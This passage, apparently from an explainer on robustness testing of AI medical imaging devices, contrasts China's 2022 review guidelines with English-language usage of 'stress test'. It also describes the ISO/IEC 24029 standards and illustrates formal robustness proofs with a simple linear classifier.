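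China's regulator comes closer to naming such tests. Its advisory 2022 guidelines for reviewing AI medical devices cover repeatability, reproducibility and robustness. The regulator also asks developers to analyse how factors such as the imaging equipment and its settings affect performance. The guidelines distinguish stress tests from adversarial tests. A stress test there uses rare or unusual real cases, whereas in many English-language papers the term refers to tests on deliberately blurred or darkened images. A foreign developer who submitted only results from blurred copies of ordinary scans might therefore have useful evidence of robustness but lack the stress test a Chinese reviewer expects.

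### What the technical standards add

The laws state only aims, so international standards are where methods are described. ISO/IEC 24029, a series on the robustness of neural networks, is voluntary and not specific to medicine. Its first part, a technical report from 2021, groups the methods into statistical, formal and empirical. A degradation test with a confidence interval is a statistical method. The second part, published in 2023, covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof instead of sampling.

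A very simple classifier shows how a proof works. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, with weights *w*ᵢ. If a tester adds the same brightness offset *b* to every pixel, and no pixel clips, the score changes by:

$$\Delta = b \sum_i w_i$$

If the weights add up to 0.5 and the brightness offset lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the score can move by at most 0.05. A patient who scores 0.56 against a threshold of 0.50 will therefore stay positive at every brightness in that range, including those nobody tested. Ordinary degradation tests cannot guarantee this, because a classifier can be right at two severities and wrong at one between them.

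Real networks are not linear, so the software has to calculate bounds on the output layer by layer. The bounds tend to become looser with each layer, and for a large network they may be too loose to prove anything, even if the network is robust. The proof also applies only to the images and the operator that the tester chose. For example, a proof that no brightness offset in the range changes the diagnosis for any of 500 test patients does not show how the network will perform on images from a new scanner, if that scanner's processing alters images in ways that a brightness offset cannot reproduce.
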